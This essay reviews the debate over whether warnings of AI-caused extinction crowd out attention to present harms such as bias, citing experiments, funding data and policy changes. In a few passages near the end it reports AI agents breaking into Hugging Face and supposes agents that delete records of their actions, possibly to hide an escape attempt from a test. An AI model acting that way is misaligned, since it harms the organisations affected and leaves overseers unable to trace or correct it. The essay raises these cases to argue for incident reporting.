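Jecker and colleagues think extinction is so dramatic that people give it too much weight and pass over harms already happening. In one preliminary study, the language model GPT-4 recommended different treatments depending on a patient's race or gender. An American court fined a lawyer $5,000 for submitting a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. In Mozambique, about 90 per cent of people have no internet access, so they hardly appear in the data that developers use to train AI.

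The paper also notes that many of the warnings come from the technology industry and from effective altruists, most of whom live in rich Western countries. People elsewhere might rank the dangers differently. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that the usual lists of immediate harms don't fit the global South well either, and points to misinformation campaigns in Kenya.

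Jecker and colleagues find it inconsistent to halt AI for fear of extinction while doing little about nuclear weapons or climate change. The objection is fair, but people could answer it by doing more about nuclear weapons rather than less about AI. Jecker and colleagues themselves conclude that people should take extinction seriously alongside everything else.

It offers little evidence that worry about extinction reduces worry about other things, and one survey it cites suggests that extinction warnings did not distract scientists from other harms. In 2023, the year of the best-known warnings, Nature asked 1,600 scientists about the use of AI in research, and 58 per cent said it could entrench bias or discrimination.

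### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about attention in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone.

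Participants then rated AI's present harms, its catastrophic risks and its benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating of *present* harms.

| Experiment | Participants | Capability (1–5) | Likelihood (1–10) | Impact (1–10) |
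|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 Americans | +0.18 | – | – |
| May 2024 | 1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons | – | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 Americans | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, these figures should be negative, but only one is. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted their results for the false positives that so many tests can produce by chance. The adjusted P value for the fall of 0.42 was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the fall did not recur in the larger experiment a month later. The only change in the table that remained clearly significant after the adjustment is the rise of 0.18, the opposite of what distraction would produce. But the researchers later suspected that the question used to measure it did not separate how likely a harm was from how bad it would be.

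The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Even so, participants in the June experiment thought AI was much more likely to cause present harms than catastrophic ones.

This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias a few minutes later, but much weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage. Participants could rate both dangers highly, whereas an editor has limited space on the front page. The control group read nothing, so the experiments didn't test what happens when extinction headlines replace others, as they might in a newspaper. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of related research, also concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

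Extinction may not hold the public's attention very well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of them work for advocacy organisations, which have their own reasons to look for persuasive messages.

### Laws, grants and staff

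Legislators, unlike survey participants, have to choose which problems to address. In *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that governments pass only so many laws a year and that funders have to set priorities. Societies spend little on deflecting asteroids, for example, because impact is unlikely and other problems are more pressing. Richards and colleagues would treat extinction by AI in much the same way, though they support some research on it.

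Much of the dispute about neglect is about probability, because people who disagree about how likely extinction is will also disagree about what share of the budget is fair. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet in the next century at one in a million. Even the superforecasters' low estimate for extinction caused by AI is thousands of times higher.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for signs that lawmakers had stopped addressing present harms and found few. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction. In October 2023, five months after leading scientists and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction, President Biden issued an executive order that also dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In 2024 California's governor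 signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, complaining that it held back innovation. The order's protections against present harms were removed by opponents of regulation, who were no more supportive of rules against extinction.

Some funding for work on present harms has also grown. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 for five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million for three years, almost four times as much per year. The grant might have been even larger without the talk of extinction. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) names funding as a strong influence on the split between researchers who study present harms and those who study long-term risks, but leaves that influence for others to investigate.

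Money for preventing extinction may also come from causes unrelated to AI. Jecker and colleagues quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who asks why anyone following effective altruism's logic would pay for malaria nets "when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". If donors to AI safety would otherwise have bought nets, children lose protection from malaria. That would also neglect a present harm, but people who looked only at AI budgets would miss it.

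Britain's AI Safety Institute is a clear case of a public body that stopped working on a present harm. Meyer (2025) reported in Fortune that the institute was partly concerned with bias and misinformation when the government announced it in 2023. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other programmes in his department would handle. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, critics saw a turn from safety to national security.

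Kyle's main priorities for the institute, however, were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, rather than extinction. He mentioned danger from the models themselves only near the end of his letter. The case still shows how work on one risk can take staff from another, because few people can test an advanced model well, and someone who spends a month on biological weapons can't spend that month on bias.

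Academic research shows less sign of crowding out. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and classed 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. Their "safety" papers include work on reliability and security that has little to do with extinction, so the share devoted to extinction must be smaller. The safety, ethics and mixed papers together made up about 6 per cent of the 102,329 that the conferences published. Each field therefore has far more potential recruits outside the two fields than in the other one.

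### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Jecker and colleagues argue that companies that profit from AI have a conflict of interest when they lead the debate about its ethics. A warning about extinction can help a company because it makes the product sound powerful, draws attention away from current complaints and toward future machines, and may lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

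Swoboda and colleagues are not persuaded that AI companies gain from alarm about extinction. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear does. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and telling legislators that a product might kill everyone invites regulation. In 2024, whistleblowers complained that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety, which a company that gained from such warnings would have little reason to do.

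That reply is weaker than it looks, because a company can gain from one warning and lose from another. An employee's report about a particular model may do it far more damage than a vague statement about the distant future. The rules companies accept are more revealing. OpenAI's chief executive signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but a year later the company opposed the California bill on catastrophic risks, which fits the charge. The pauses of 2026 fit it less well, since OpenAI and Anthropic gave up weeks of progress on their most valuable products.

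People who don't speak for the companies give much the same warning. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, left Google in 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect Google. The companies' conflict of interest is still a good reason to have the danger judged by outsiders they didn't choose.

### Shared causes

Kasirzadeh rejects the sharp separation between the two concerns. If smaller harms can build up into a collapse, as on her accumulative route, then people who fight disinformation and surveillance are also working against an existential catastrophe. She argues that separate risk frameworks leave gaps in which harms can build up unnoticed. Methods can also pass from one field to the other. Researchers first wanted interpretable models, whose decisions people can understand, partly to deal with social harms such as bias, and others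 now study the inner workings of advanced models to find out whether they are dangerous.

Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* describes how people who leave decisions about hiring and lending to algorithms get less practice at making such judgements and gradually get worse at them. The essay argues that fear of a cataclysm is overblown and that talk of doomsday hides this subtle loss. But people need judgement to correct any mistake, so anyone worried about permanent disempowerment should worry about this loss too.

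Loss of control also became a present harm in 2026, though on a small scale. In one incident, AI agents broke into Hugging Face and harmed the company. Someone who cares only about present harms therefore has a reason to study loss of control.

Kasirzadeh's argument is limited because present harms call for redress even if they don't make a collapse more likely. A woman who loses a job because of biased software would have just as strong a claim if the accumulative route were impossible. People who defend work on bias only as a way to prevent extinction concede too much to those who would cut that work.

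Kasirzadeh also accepts that the two kinds of danger need different institutions. A sudden takeover calls for central control of advanced AI, much like the control of nuclear weapons, while slowly accumulating harms call for many bodies, each overseeing one part of society. She wants both, though a government would have to fund them.

### Incident reports and open release

Some measures serve both concerns with little extra effort. Kasirzadeh wants monitoring that tracks individual AI incidents and their combined effects. Suppose 40 organisations use AI agents built on the same model, and about once a year in each organisation, an agent deletes the record of its actions. Each organisation sees one odd event and blames a bug. If they all had to report these events to one office, it would see about 40 a year and could make the developer explain them.

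The bank's missing record might have shown why the agent refused someone a loan, and the applicant needs it to appeal. The same habit in an agent at an AI laboratory could hide an attempt to escape from a test. One investigation would help the applicant and might reveal a danger to everyone. But if organisations had to report only events that could kill more than 50 people, the bank would never report anything, and the office would miss most of the pattern.

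Limits on open release mainly address the concern about extinction. A developer releases a model openly by letting anyone download it and run it on their own computers. Nobody can recall the copies, so a government that fears losing control of AI has a reason to ban the open release of the most capable models. A ban does nothing for a job applicant whom biased software has rejected. Richards and colleagues warn that it could also get in the way of rules that promote transparency or prevent monopolies. Outside researchers could no longer examine the model's inner workings for bias, and small companies would have to pay a few large ones for access.

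The government could give approved researchers supervised access to the model. That would recover much of the transparency, but the scheme would need staff, and the small companies would still depend on the large ones. Other work could reduce present harm but, on some views of the danger, would do nothing to prevent extinction. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of cleaning prejudice out of training data. A laboratory with one team to spare would have to choose between cleaning its data and testing whether its model obeys an order to shut down.
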